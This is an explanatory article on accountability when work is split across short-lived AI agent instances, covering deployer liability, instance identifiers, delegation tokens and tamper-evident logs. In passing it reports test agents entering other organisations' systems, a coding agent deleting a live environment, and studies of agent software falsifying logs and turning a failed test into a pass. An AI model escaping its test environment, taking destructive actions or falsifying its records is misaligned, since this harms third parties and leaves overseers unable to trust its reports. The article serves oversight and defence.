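# Accountability when AI work is split across many short-lived agent instances

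## How work is split among short-lived agents

A multi-agent AI system divides a large task among many running copies of a trained model. Each copy works on one piece, returns a result and often then shuts down, keeping no memory of the job and no record of its own. Programmers use such systems to write software, security teams use them to look for flaws in it, and AI laboratories use them to prove theorems. The number of copies ranges from three to about ten thousand. If the combined work later turns out to be wrong, the copies that did it may no longer exist, and it is not obvious who or what should be held responsible for the damage.

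### From brief to combined result

A *model* is the trained system. Its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same however many copies run. An *instance* is one run of a model, with its own instructions and working text. Its *context* is everything it can see while it works, from its instructions to its results so far. According to Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents differ only in their context, their underlying model and their scaffolding (the ordinary software that gives a model its tools and carries its messages).

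A programmer who inherits an unfamiliar codebase might ask Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to explain it. Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* (2026) includes a prompt for a nearly identical job. The instance that receives the request becomes the *orchestrator*, which divides the job, briefs other instances and combines what they return. Here it starts three *subagents*, which Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK* defines as separate agent instances that a main agent can start for focused subtasks. One lists the points where other programs can call the software, another works out the structure of the database, and the third traces what happens when a user logs in. Each starts with a fresh context that includes its brief but not the programmer's conversation with the orchestrator. The subagents cannot talk to one another. Each reads perhaps dozens of files and sends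 back a summary, which ends its part in the job. The orchestrator then combines the summaries into a single answer.

A *handoff* occurs whenever one instance passes instructions or results to another. Even this small job has six, with three briefs sent out and three summaries returned. Handoffs can also happen in sequence. In another of Anthropic's examples, one subagent designs an interface and writes the design to a file, a second builds the software from that file, and a third writes tests. The second subagent never communicates directly with the first, so it can't ask about a condition that the first worked out but didn't include in the file.

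Some subagents last beyond a single answer. In *How Agents Manage Other Agents*, Schmid (2026) describes four patterns, the simplest of which is a single call that returns a result. Schmid reports that better models have also made it practical for an agent to manage a pool of persistent workers, or for agents to message each other directly.

### What an instance leaves behind

A subagent's summary covers only a small part of what it read and wrote. The documentation for AI SDK, a toolkit for building AI applications, describes a subagent that uses hundreds of thousands of tokens (the word fragments in which models read and write) and returns perhaps 1,000 to the orchestrator. The rest includes files the subagent opened and set aside, explanations it tried and dropped, and qualifications left out of the summary. This material is lost when the instance ends unless software outside the instance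 has stored it. Running an instance does not change the model's weights, so if a new instance of the same model is later asked why the work came out as it did, it has no record of that work beyond what someone puts in its context.

Files, messages and logs can all survive after an instance ends, but they preserve different things. A code file shows the result but not the reasons for it. A message shows what one instance told another, which may be less than the sender had found. A log can record every command and the time it ran, if the people running the system chose to keep one.

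In some projects, continuity between sessions depends mostly on files. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents working in parallel on one shared codebase to write a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. They produced 100,000 lines over nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of $20,000. That is about 125 sessions per agent, so "agent" here means something closer to a role filled by many sessions than to a single run.

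A *persistent agent* keeps memory, accounts or an identity from one task to the next, whereas a *short-lived instance* ends with its task and carries no memory forward. The distinction is not always sharp. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) describes agents that seem to their users to run continuously but are inactive most of the time. An event starts a session, and the agent does its work and records what happened in a store that the next run can use. Builders decide how long an agent lasts, and the same model could serve in either design, depending on whether the surrounding software saves the state and loads it again. Replacement can also be gradual. *Crazy Agent Scale* (Wroblewski, 2026), a set of notes from an industry event, describes a practice in which a long-running agent shares its knowledge with a new one before being retired.

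### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, was whether a smooth flow obeying these equations can break down, with speeds that grow without bound in a finite time. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution that its agents had found, along with a machine-checked proof, and a dispute over credit began almost at once. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company organised the work.

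On 1 September, staff set agents to work on all the open Millennium problems and a few others, using an internal model that was still in training. They divided the agents into groups. Agents could message others in their group, run code and read a stored copy of the internet. Different groups received different variants of each problem. For Navier–Stokes, some tried to prove that flows stay smooth, while others tried to disprove it. The first surprising result was on an easier question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. Nearly 100 agents resolved it in about 50 hours.

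OpenAI then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler result. Staff encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later they used Codex, the company's coding agent, to consolidate the most useful insights from each group, and wrote follow-up prompts based on them. The group that succeeded received this kind of guidance and had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. It produced its answer on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started.

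Agents working on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens. The totals for all the problems were 4.9 million messages and about 300 billion tokens. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports an estimate by OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck that the computing cost several million dollars. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, estimates that 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, a released OpenAI model. The Navier–Stokes agents produced roughly 48,000 tokens for each message they sent. Unless the messages were very long, most of each agent's working was never sent to other agents, and people would need a great deal of time to read even the messages.

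Partway through the run, OpenAI moved its agents to a newly available, further-trained version of the model. The agents therefore did not run on a single set of weights throughout, and an idea that arose under the earlier version could have reached the proof through the later one. People also steered the search by choosing the variants, reassigning the agents and passing insights between groups. The run is good evidence that thousands of agents can share one piece of work, but weaker evidence about how short-lived they were, because OpenAI does not say how long each agent lasted or whether new instances took over from old ones.

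Two months later Anthropic described a team with a simpler chain of command. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, reports that 1,000 agents with a shared database reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which a computer can check line by line. According to Imperatrice (2026), in *1 000 agents IA et 30 heures pour vérifier un théorème*, one lead agent had 999 assistants, and no human directed them. They finished in 30 hours, while a first attempt in September with dozens of agents took eleven days. The two attempts used different models, so the speedup can't be attributed to the extra agents alone.

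### When splitting the work helps

Jobs are divided mainly because context is limited. A long session fills up with file contents and half-finished attempts, which slow the responses and raise the cost. In *The Orchestrator's Tax*, Garg (2026) argues that a subagent is valuable more for what it keeps out of the orchestrator's context than for its speed, though Garg calls the work exploratory and bases it on one incident. Speed is also a reason to divide a job when its parts do not depend on each other. A deployer can also give subagents different permissions, so that one doing research may read files but not change them.

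Work is also split so that review is independent. An instance that reviews its own work still has its earlier reasoning in context, which makes it easy to agree with that reasoning. Teaching slides from UT Austin recommend giving a fresh instance the changed code without the builder's account of it. They also caution that the new context is "not automatically smarter".

The measured gains from splitting work among agents depend heavily on the task. In 2025 Anthropic reported, in a passage that Willison quotes, that a lead agent with parallel subagents beat a single agent by 90.2% on an internal evaluation of research tasks. The advantage was greatest for questions that branch in several independent directions. In 2026 Anthropic gave 45 Claude Mythos Preview agents a shared forum and the same prompt, and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. They found 266 flaws using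 27 million tokens. Agents working separately, each on an assigned part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. However, about half of the flaws the forum group found were outside the directories assigned to the separate agents. Within those directories, the two methods used about the same number of tokens per flaw.

Agents do worse when the parts of the work depend on one another. Anthropic also had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a computer game for 12 hours. As the teams grew, a smaller share of their proposed code changes made it into the final program, and the drop was steep with older models. Several newer models avoided conflicts mainly by having each agent keep to its own files. Other slides from UT Austin describe a different problem in Carlini's compiler project, where all 16 agents hit the same bug and their fixes overlapped. Adding agents didn't help until the project's software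 divided the job so that each one faced a different failure.

By October 2026 Anthropic was advising business customers to remove subagents they did not need. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) describes companies that give every team or type of problem its own subagent, until the system becomes a copy of the organisation chart. In comparisons across several deployments, a single agent with *skills*, which are instructions it loads only when a task calls for them, frequently produced better work than a set of subagents, often faster and more cheaply. The article keeps a place for subagents in these cases:

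- a single agent gets measurably worse as its context fills up
- several tasks can run in parallel, each in a fresh context that nobody needs afterwards
- one agent struggles to pick the right tools, or its instructions conflict

In an earlier guide, Anthropic warned against splitting small jobs, edits to the same file, and chains in which each step needs the full output of the previous one.

These comparisons come from a vendor's work with mostly unnamed customers, so they are more useful for identifying common mistakes than for measuring how often they occur. These mistakes directly affect who is accountable for what. *Anthropic rät von Subagenten-Wildwuchs ab* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German-language summary, describes three of them. Every handoff is a summary and loses detail. Teams build overlapping subagents with no clear owner. Each team tests its own part, but nobody measures the result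 as a whole. Removing a needless subagent therefore removes a place where information is lost, and perhaps also one where a team can assume that another has checked the work.

### The payroll server

*Accountability* is a duty to explain one's conduct to someone entitled to ask about it, and to be judged on that conduct and face consequences. It is easily confused with several things that help produce it, and a hypothetical case shows how they differ.

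A company uses an agent system to cut its bill for rented servers. The orchestrator's brief defines an unused server as one that has been idle for 48 hours. Instance A checks activity over one Saturday and Sunday and lists a server that runs the payroll and is idle at weekends. Instance B receives the list and approves it. Instance C receives the approved list and deletes the server. Each instance ends after returning its result, and the orchestrator ends after reporting the saving. Some days later the payroll fails and the staff go unpaid.

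*Oversight* means watching the work and being able to step in. An administrator who read A's list on the Sunday evening could have removed the payroll server from it. *Failure attribution* means finding which instance, and which of its steps, caused the failure. Here an investigator would have to weigh the 48-hour rule, the weekend check, the approval and the deletion. *Behavioural consistency* is about whether copies in the same position act alike. A hundred copies of A, given the same brief on the same weekend, might all have listed the server.

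None of these amounts to accountability. Even if an investigator conclusively traces the failure to A's weekend check, A has ended, so it cannot explain itself or be penalized. A new instance of the same model could read A's log and write a plausible explanation, but it would have no memory of the work. The company may owe its staff their wages and an apology well before anyone knows which step went wrong.

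There are four competing views on where accountability should lie. The first is that the *deployer*, the person or organisation that puts the system to use, should answer for everything its instances do, because it chose to run them and is still there afterwards. The second is that the system should record what every instance received, did and passed on, so that people can use this linked record, or *trace*, to explain the work once the instances have gone. The third is that developers should build lasting agents with their own identities and track records, so that the agents themselves can be judged and sanctioned. The fourth is that people should check the work before they rely on it, and worry much less about which instance produced it.

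## The case for holding the deployer responsible

If a company uses short-lived agent instances to run its payroll and one instance's error leaves staff unpaid, that instance can neither pay them nor explain what it did. Punishing it would not deter later instances, because they start from the same weights whatever happened to it. The company that deployed it can pay the staff, can be sued, and has a reason to prevent a second failure.

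The company also made the choices that let the failure happen. People there wrote the 48-hour rule, gave C permission to delete servers without first switching them off for a month, and decided that B's approval was enough, although B saw only A's list and had no separate evidence about which servers mattered. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, argue more generally that what looks like a system's decision always depends on objectives, limits and permissions that people chose. They object to the word "autonomous" because engineers use it for software that runs without a prompt at each step, while moral philosophers use it for a being that can bind itself to principles. An organisation that blames a failure on its system's autonomy uses the word in the philosophers' sense and draws attention away from whoever set the permissions.

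If the deploying company is responsible, the staff can claim their wages without waiting for an investigation. If the company believes the model's developer sold it a defective product, it has the contract and the logs it needs to pursue that claim itself. A company that expects to pay for failures also has a reason to narrow its agents' permissions in advance.

### Finding the account behind an agent

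Nobody doubts whose agents deleted the payroll server, but an outsider harmed by an agent often doesn't know who deployed it. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib use the term *thin identity* for the link that outsider is missing, which connects every action an AI takes to a human *principal*, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. In their invented example, set in 2030, a householder lets an assistant speed up a slow internet connection. The assistant starts 17 copies of itself, which consult other companies' models and a mapping service. Three months later FBI agents arrive because the home network has been using a defence contractor's network. Some of the AI agents no longer exist, and nobody says that the agent that authorised the link to the contractor's network was theirs.

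Arbel and colleagues compare thin identity to the know-your-customer rules in banking, which require banks to identify their customers so that investigators can connect a payment to a person, even without knowing which clerk or computer handled it. Thin identity could likewise work for thousands of instances, however briefly each one runs, because it requires identifying only the principal. A court can then consider whether the principal was careless, and may find that they were not. Arbel and colleagues also expect people to resist thin identity. Anyone who uses agents risks liability and so has some reason to prefer that the agents' actions be hard to trace, and starting a new instance is far easier than stealing a person's identity.

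Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026), in *Who Owns This Agent?*, offer a way to do part of this tracing. Many of the most capable agents depend on a model that a vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic hosts. The victim can see what the agent does but not which account is behind it. The vendor logs every call to the model against an account, but has no quick way to pick out the relevant session from all those running at once. The protocol plants something distinctive in what the agent reads, then looks for it in the vendor's logs:

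1. A victim reports the agent to an authority, such as the police or a platform's abuse team. The authority works out what the agent reads and secretly chooses a set of signals, which the paper calls canaries.
2. The authority places the signals in that material and notes when the agent reads them. If the agent accepts messages, the authority can simply write to it. Otherwise it has to predict where the agent will go next and leave the signals there.
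3. The authority sends the signals and a narrow time window to each participating vendor.
4. Each vendor searches the sessions that were active in that window and ranks those containing enough of the signals. It can then warn or suspend the account holder, or pass the details to the authority under legal process.

The simplest signal is a unique string, such as an invented reference code in a support message. Some operators might strip out such strings, so the protocol can also use features of meaning or style, such as a caller's mood or the topic of a conversation. These features are common, so the vendor looks for a combination of them.

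Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on synthetic conversations, on web pages and on an agent that solved security puzzles. When nothing filtered the agent's input, the search recovered every code they had planted in the conversations and in the puzzles' server responses. They then planted five features of meaning or style at a time, with these results:

| Setting | Features needed for a match | Marked cases found | Unmarked cases wrongly matched |
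|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 1.5% |
| Security puzzles | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 3.6% |

In a window with 10,000 unrelated conversations, an error rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 false matches. Planting nine features and requiring six would cut that to about 20, but the search would then find only 79.0% of the marked conversations. The matches are therefore a shortlist for people to review, and a vendor that suspended every matched customer would punish many innocent ones. The marked web pages and puzzle sessions were also longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made them easier to detect. Operators who rewrite or filter what their agents read can lower the recovery rate, sometimes sharply, but this often makes the agents' work worse.

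The protocol cannot trace operators who run a model on their own machines, and it depends on vendors keeping logs and cooperating. Someone also has to plant the signals while the agent is still reading, so an instance that does one harmful thing and ends cannot be traced. If the operator keeps sending new instances from the same account, tracing a later one identifies that account. But a vendor that never checked who opened the account may have only a false name to hand over, so this kind of tracing works best alongside identity checks like those banks use.

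### Many hands inside one company

Staff who know that their employer is responsible may still want to know who inside the company should explain what happened. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, describes the *problem of many hands*, in which so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, applies the problem to companies and other large organisations. Blaming individuals can mean punishing people who could not have prevented the harm, while blaming only the organisation treats all its members as equally guilty or equally innocent.

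Thompson uses the standard test, under which people are responsible for an outcome to the extent that they helped cause it and did not act in ignorance or under compulsion. At the payroll company, those responsible could include the engineer who wrote the 48-hour rule, the manager who granted permission to delete, and whoever decided that one instance could approve another's list. Each can say that the others might have prevented the outcome. The engineer can add that any colleague would have written the same rule. Thompson rejects this excuse because it would also clear every colleague, leaving nobody responsible. Splitting the work among instances makes the problem worse, because everyone can also point to A, B or C, and those instances cannot accept a share of the blame.

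Thompson's remedy is to make particular people responsible for how the organisation works. They need enough knowledge to spot its faults and enough independence to report them. If they neglect that duty, they can be held responsible for the next failure, even when many others contributed. Thompson concedes the irony that this involves even more people. At the payroll company, one named person could be responsible for the rules on what agents may delete. That person would have to explain the failure, though the company would still owe the wages.

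The company has to choose that person with care. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) takes its name from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a *moral crumple zone*, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having had little control over it, which protects the system's reputation. One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were supplying cooling water, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a key tank, and managers had known for weeks about problems with the pipe where the trouble began.

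In the payroll case, the nearest person is the administrator who could have read A's list on the Sunday evening. If the company had required that administrator to approve hundreds of lists a week, with no note of what each server did, it would have had someone to blame, but the approvals would not have given anyone real control.

A dispute over an outage at Amazon raised a similar question. In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that an Amazon cloud service had been interrupted for 13 hours the previous December, after engineers let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes. The agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It said the interruption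 affected only one service in one region, and that it had since added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems.

Both accounts leave Amazon responsible, since it built the tool, ran it and employed the engineers. They disagree about what went wrong inside the company. "User error" blames an engineer with too much access, as Elish's argument predicts. But Amazon's remedy was peer review, which affects how everyone works. This suggests that at least part of the fault lay in a design that let one engineer's agent make such a change without a second person's approval.

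### Blame for what nobody foresaw

One objection is that deployers will be blamed for things they could not have foreseen. Matthias (2004) gives the classic version in *The responsibility gap*, arguing that people can fairly be held responsible only if they had control, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen differently. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator through a manual that specifies what the machine will do. A machine that learns while in use disrupts this arrangement. One of Matthias's examples is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, at considerable financial cost. The manufacturer could not have predicted or prevented that particular mistake. Matthias calls it a *responsibility gap* when nobody has enough control over a machine's actions to take responsibility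 for them.

The payroll case fits this description poorly. The instances' weights did not change while they worked, so the failure did not come from anything the model learned on the job. The mistake was also an ordinary one, since a 48-hour rule will eventually catch a server that is idle at weekends. Thompson argued in a 2017 essay that executives who plead ignorance need not have foreseen the specific mistake to be responsible, as long as they should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. Anyone who lets software delete servers to save money should expect it to delete a useful one eventually.

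A more careful company would be harder to blame. Suppose it had required 30 idle days, tested the system for months and had a well-informed person approve each deletion. If an instance then misreported a log in a way nobody had seen before, a negligence claim would probably fail because the company had taken reasonable care.

Those who hold the deployer responsible can answer with *strict liability*, a duty to pay for the harm an activity causes however much care was taken. The company chose to use agents and kept the savings, while the staff had no say. The company can also buy insurance and consider the premium when deciding how many agents to run. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, and describes society as sharing, through taxes and insurance, the cost of accidents that are nobody's fault. Strict liability separates the two kinds of responsibility. The company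 owes the wages even if nobody there deserves blame, so the staff can be paid without anyone being falsely called careless.

Holding the deployer responsible could discourage useful work, especially by small firms, and it makes deployers pay for flaws in models they cannot inspect. A right to recover money from the developer would ease the second problem. Liability rules also do not help if the deployer cannot pay.

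Arbel and colleagues argue that human liability falls short even when the principal is careful and solvent, because no principal can monitor every decision an agent makes without losing the benefit of delegating. They compare relying on it to having a legal system that could hold Wal-Mart liable for an employee's murders but could not punish the employee. They propose AI-run legal entities that courts could sanction directly. Their comparison is less persuasive for short-lived instances, because an employee has a future to protect and instance A had none beyond its weekend check. Pressure on the deployer may be imperfect, but the deployer will still exist next month and can change how the next instances work.

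### What current law requires

Tang and Saadé (2026), in *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, find that the law on agency, product liability and contracts gives only partial guidance when AI agents cause harm. Recent AI laws mostly add duties to keep records and report incidents, and do less to establish who must pay.

The EU's AI Act has the most direct rules on logging, which apply to systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. These systems must record events automatically, and providers and deployers must keep any logs they control for at least six months. Deployers must also assign competent people to oversee the system. However, Medsker and Virmani report that the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law, has pushed meaningful enforcement back to 2027–2028. A tool for cutting server bills would probably not count as high-risk.

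The EU has also withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to prove their claims. Its revised Product Liability Directive imposes a form of strict liability for defective software that reaches the market after 9 December 2026. But that liability falls mainly on manufacturers and does not cover purely financial losses such as late wages.

In the United States, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most advanced models, so neither would affect the payroll company. Both require large developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. California's law has been in force since January 2026. New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

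None of these laws places duties on a single instance or requires anyone to identify one. A log kept under the EU AI Act might show what a particular instance did, but the Act's logging rules apply to the system as a whole. SB 53 requires developers to assess the risk that a model will evade human control, but as Arbel and colleagues point out, it does not specify how to attribute an evasion when a system spans millions of instances.

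### Who answered for the 2026 incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents they were testing had entered other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agents had entered those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Chocron and colleagues, investigators identified the source only when the two companies' separate inquiries connected. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found three incidents, as Chan reports in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage* (2026). It began contacting the affected organisations itself. Two had not noticed anything, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third.

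The Philadelphia Inquirer's *They said they would build AI safely. Then it went rogue* (2026) reports that Meta disclosed a similar incident, and that both Meta and Anthropic attributed their cases to a configuration mistake by Irregular, a company that helped run the tests. Irregular said it had resolved the problem and was developing new standards for safe testing. On the view that the deployer is responsible, the laboratories owe the affected organisations an answer because they chose to run the tests, and they can settle Irregular's share of the responsibility with the company afterwards.

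Public officials also directed their warnings and subpoenas at the companies and their leaders. Fifteen Republican state attorneys general warned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the company might have broken the law and told it to keep its records (Mack, 2026, *GOP AGs warn OpenAI's Altman to preserve records*). The demand included notes that an agent had left for itself (Stan, 2026, *15 states put OpenAI on notice over the Hugging Face hack*). On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced an investigation into both OpenAI and Altman (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026) and subpoenaed the company (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack*). California's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI (Law360, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*).

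These investigations show whom officials expect to answer for the incidents, but they don't establish that anyone is liable. OpenAI and Anthropic had built the models they were testing, so officials did not have to choose between a developer and a separate deployer. The inquiries also depend heavily on what the companies recorded and chose to disclose. Two of the organisations in Anthropic's cases learned of the incidents only because Anthropic searched its own test runs and told them.

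## The case for recording what every instance does

Anthropic could find its three intrusions because it had kept records of its test runs. Supporters of recording want every agent system to keep such records. They argue that instances can be short-lived as long as their records are preserved. The records have to distinguish one instance from another, show whose authority each one used, and be hard to falsify.

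### Telling one instance from another

A model's name and version do not show which instance of it did something. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) compare the problem to identifying aircraft. Each Boeing 747 has its own tail number, which is linked to that aircraft's maintenance and incident history. Instances of a model can also differ in ways that matter to an investigator. One may have had unusual instructions, and an attacker may have hijacked another. Chan and colleagues therefore propose giving each instance an identifier, with attached information such as the deployer's name and any earlier incidents.

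Existing accounts are too coarse to show which instance did what. An API key, the secret string that software sends when it calls an online service, usually identifies a user or a device. If the payroll company runs instances A, B and C under one key, their calls appear to come from the same customer, so the service can identify the company but can't distinguish A's check from B's approval.

Identifiers are more useful when they link to each other. In one of Chan and colleagues' examples, a user tells an instance to run an influence campaign, and it starts many more instances, each aimed at one person. If each new instance's identifier points back to the original instance, an investigator who catches one of them can find the source. The identifier also has to outlast the instance. Chan and colleagues leave open how long it should be kept, because storage is limited and some uses need longer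 records than others.

Attackers could forge identifiers or attach genuine ones to their own instances, so the scheme needs digital signatures, which are codes that only the holder of a secret key can produce but others can check. Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (November 2025) described such schemes as early work and said it was too soon to judge whether they would be effective or practical at scale.

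### Passing on limited authority

An identifier does not show that an instance had permission to act. A *delegation token* does. It is a signed message that sets out what its holder may do and on whose behalf. Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, describes a token that gains a block at each handoff:

1. The person or system that starts the job signs an authority block. It lists the permitted actions, a spending limit, the maximum number of handoffs and an expiry time.
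2. Each agent that passes work on signs a delegation block, which names the recipient and the purpose. This block can narrow the permissions but cannot widen them.
3. The agent that does the work can add a completion block, with the cost and a fingerprint of the result.

At the payroll company, the first block might allow the orchestrator to read activity records and delete servers. The orchestrator would pass A only the permission to read, and C only the permission to delete servers on the approved list. If A tried to delete something, the cloud service would refuse. The token would not have saved the payroll server, however, because that server was on the approved list and C was authorized to delete it.

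Narrowing permissions at each step matters because a subagent that only has to summarise a file, an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), should not inherit permission to change it. OAuth, the standard behind many "log in with" buttons, can already record a chain of parties acting for one another, but according to *Bounded Agents* (2026), it does not reduce their permissions at each step. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) explains that the newer token formats Macaroons and Biscuit support this because any holder can add restrictions and none can remove them. Prakash's design builds on Biscuit.

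The service that receives a token has to check the entire chain. In the scheme that *AgentCap* (2026) describes, the service works back from the latest holder to the original grant, checking each signature and whether anyone has withdrawn permission. A manager who cancels the original grant therefore disables every token that came from it. *SentinelAgent* (2026) adds the rule that every chain must begin with a human user, so anyone who traces an action back through its chain will find a person they can ask about it.

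None of this requires agents to be long-lived. In Prakash's scheme, a short-lived subagent can use its own public key as its identity, without registering anywhere. Each delegation block takes 340–380 bytes, so one block for each of the 10,000 agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes group would fill less than 4 megabytes. In a test with a working multi-agent system, the scheme's tokens added 2.35 milliseconds, under 0.1% of the total time. Adoption is the larger obstacle. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 servers that offer tools to agents, none of which checked who was calling.

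### The payroll server's trace

Tokens show what an instance was allowed to do, and a log has to show what it did. A useful entry needs at least these fields, along with the time:

- the *caller* and the *callee*, meaning whoever made the request and whoever or whatever received it
- the *parent step*, the earlier entry that led to this one
- the *model version* that the instance ran on
- the *brief*, in its exact words
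- the *permissions* the instance held
- the *tool call*, including the details of the request
- the *result*

Many logs record a tool call but leave out its details. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a log that shows an agent querying a database but not what it asked for or what came back. An investigator can see that the agent ran a query but may be unable to reconstruct what happened.

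Here is the payroll company's trace up to the deletion. All the instances ran on the same model version, so the table omits that field.

| Entry | Parent | Caller → callee | Permissions | Brief or tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Manager → orchestrator | Read records, delete servers | Remove unused servers, meaning those idle for 48 hours | Job starts |
| 2 | 1 | Orchestrator → A | Read records | List the unused servers | A starts |
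| 3 | 2 | A → monitoring tool | Read records | Get activity for Saturday and Sunday | Payroll server shows none |
| 4 | 3 | A → orchestrator | Read records | Return the list | List includes payroll server |
| 5 | 4 | Orchestrator → B | Read A's list | Approve or reject the list | B starts |
| 6 | 5 | B → orchestrator | Read A's list | Return the decision | Approved |
| 7 | 6 | Orchestrator → C | Delete listed servers | Delete the servers on the list | C starts |
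| 8 | 7 | C → cloud service | Delete listed servers | Delete the payroll server | Deleted |

An investigator can start at entry 8 and follow the parent steps back. Entry 3 shows that A looked at only two days of activity, both on a weekend. B made no tool call between entries 5 and 6, so it approved the list without gathering any other evidence. No instance looked up what the server was for, so the trace doesn't include that information, and a reader has to notice the gap. The reader also can't determine from the log alone which of these facts caused the failure.

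### Showing that nobody changed the log

The payroll company keeps this log itself, and someone there may want to change it once its staff sue. For example, an employee could edit entry 3 so that A appears to have checked 30 days of activity.

A *hash function* makes such edits detectable. It turns any text into a short string, and changing even one character of the text produces a completely different string. In a *hash chain*, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. If H is the function, e₁ is the first entry and the sign ‖ means "joined to", the chain begins like this:

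h₁ = H(e₁)
h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ e₂)
h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ e₃)

The chain continues in the same way to h₈. Editing entry 3 changes h₃, which changes h₄ and every later hash. An auditor who received h₈ on the day of the deletion can recompute the chain from the log, get a different final hash and know that someone has altered the log.

But if h₈ never left the company, the employee can recalculate every hash from h₃ onwards and produce a false log that is consistent. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), which proposes a defence for robots controlled by language models, warns that an attacker can also delete a chain or replace it with a new one. The remedy is to sign the latest hash regularly or deposit it with a separate trusted service. Entries since the last deposit remain exposed, so the payroll company might deposit a hash after every deletion.

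In a *Merkle tree*, the company hashes each of the eight entries, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, and finally a single *root*, which it deposits outside the company. To prove that entry 3 was in the log, it hands over that entry with three hashes: those for entry 4, the pair 1–2 and the group 5–8. The auditor combines them and compares the result with the root. For a log of about a million entries, 20 hashes are enough. The company can therefore show entry 3 to the staff's lawyers without revealing the other entries, whereas with the simple chain above it would have to produce every later entry too.

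That proof shows that entry 3 belongs to the log, but not that the log is complete. Both methods show only that nobody has changed the entries since the company deposited the hash. The techniques are well established, and *KYA* (2026) traces hash-chained audit logs back to 1997. However, *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that the EU AI Act's logging rules do not require cryptographic protection against tampering.

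### Logs that were false from the start

A hash chain cannot detect an entry that was false when the software wrote it. In an agent system, the same software usually calls the tools and writes the log. In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) modified one such program to falsify its log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence that the model had never produced. The program's own hash chain passed verification in all 28 runs.

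Logs can also be wrong without anyone intending it. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 logs had gaps from this or a similar cause, yet all 19 looked complete. Dai and colleagues also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

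Reading the logs carefully does not solve the problem. Three AI models that read them correctly named the fault being repaired in 74–91% of runs. But when the researchers changed one item in a log, the model best at telling changed logs from untouched ones noticed only 49% of the changes, and it wrongly flagged 5% of the untouched logs. Groups of three human readers, deciding by majority, noticed 37% of the changes.

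The researchers had much more success with a second log, written by a separate process that the agent software could not alter. It recorded everything that passed between the software and the model, every program that ran, and every file that changed. Comparing the two logs revealed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 clean logs. In a harder trial, the software also changed a failed test to a pass before reporting it to the model, so the record of their exchanges contained the false result. The researchers could still detect it from the record of programs in all 11 cases.

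These runs lasted at most seven minutes each, so they were very different from a job with thousands of agents. Still, the payroll case may already have two independent records: the model vendor's copy of every call and the cloud service's record of the deletion. In Dai and colleagues' tests, one vendor's copies of 708 calls matched the second log exactly. An investigator who obtains such records does not have to rely on the company's account alone.

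### Following a mistake forwards

The payroll trace is a single line, but in a larger system one instance's output may feed dozens of other instances. A *provenance graph* records those connections. Many such graphs follow the World Wide Web Consortium's PROV standard, which has three basic parts: pieces of data, the activities that use or produce them, and the people or software responsible.

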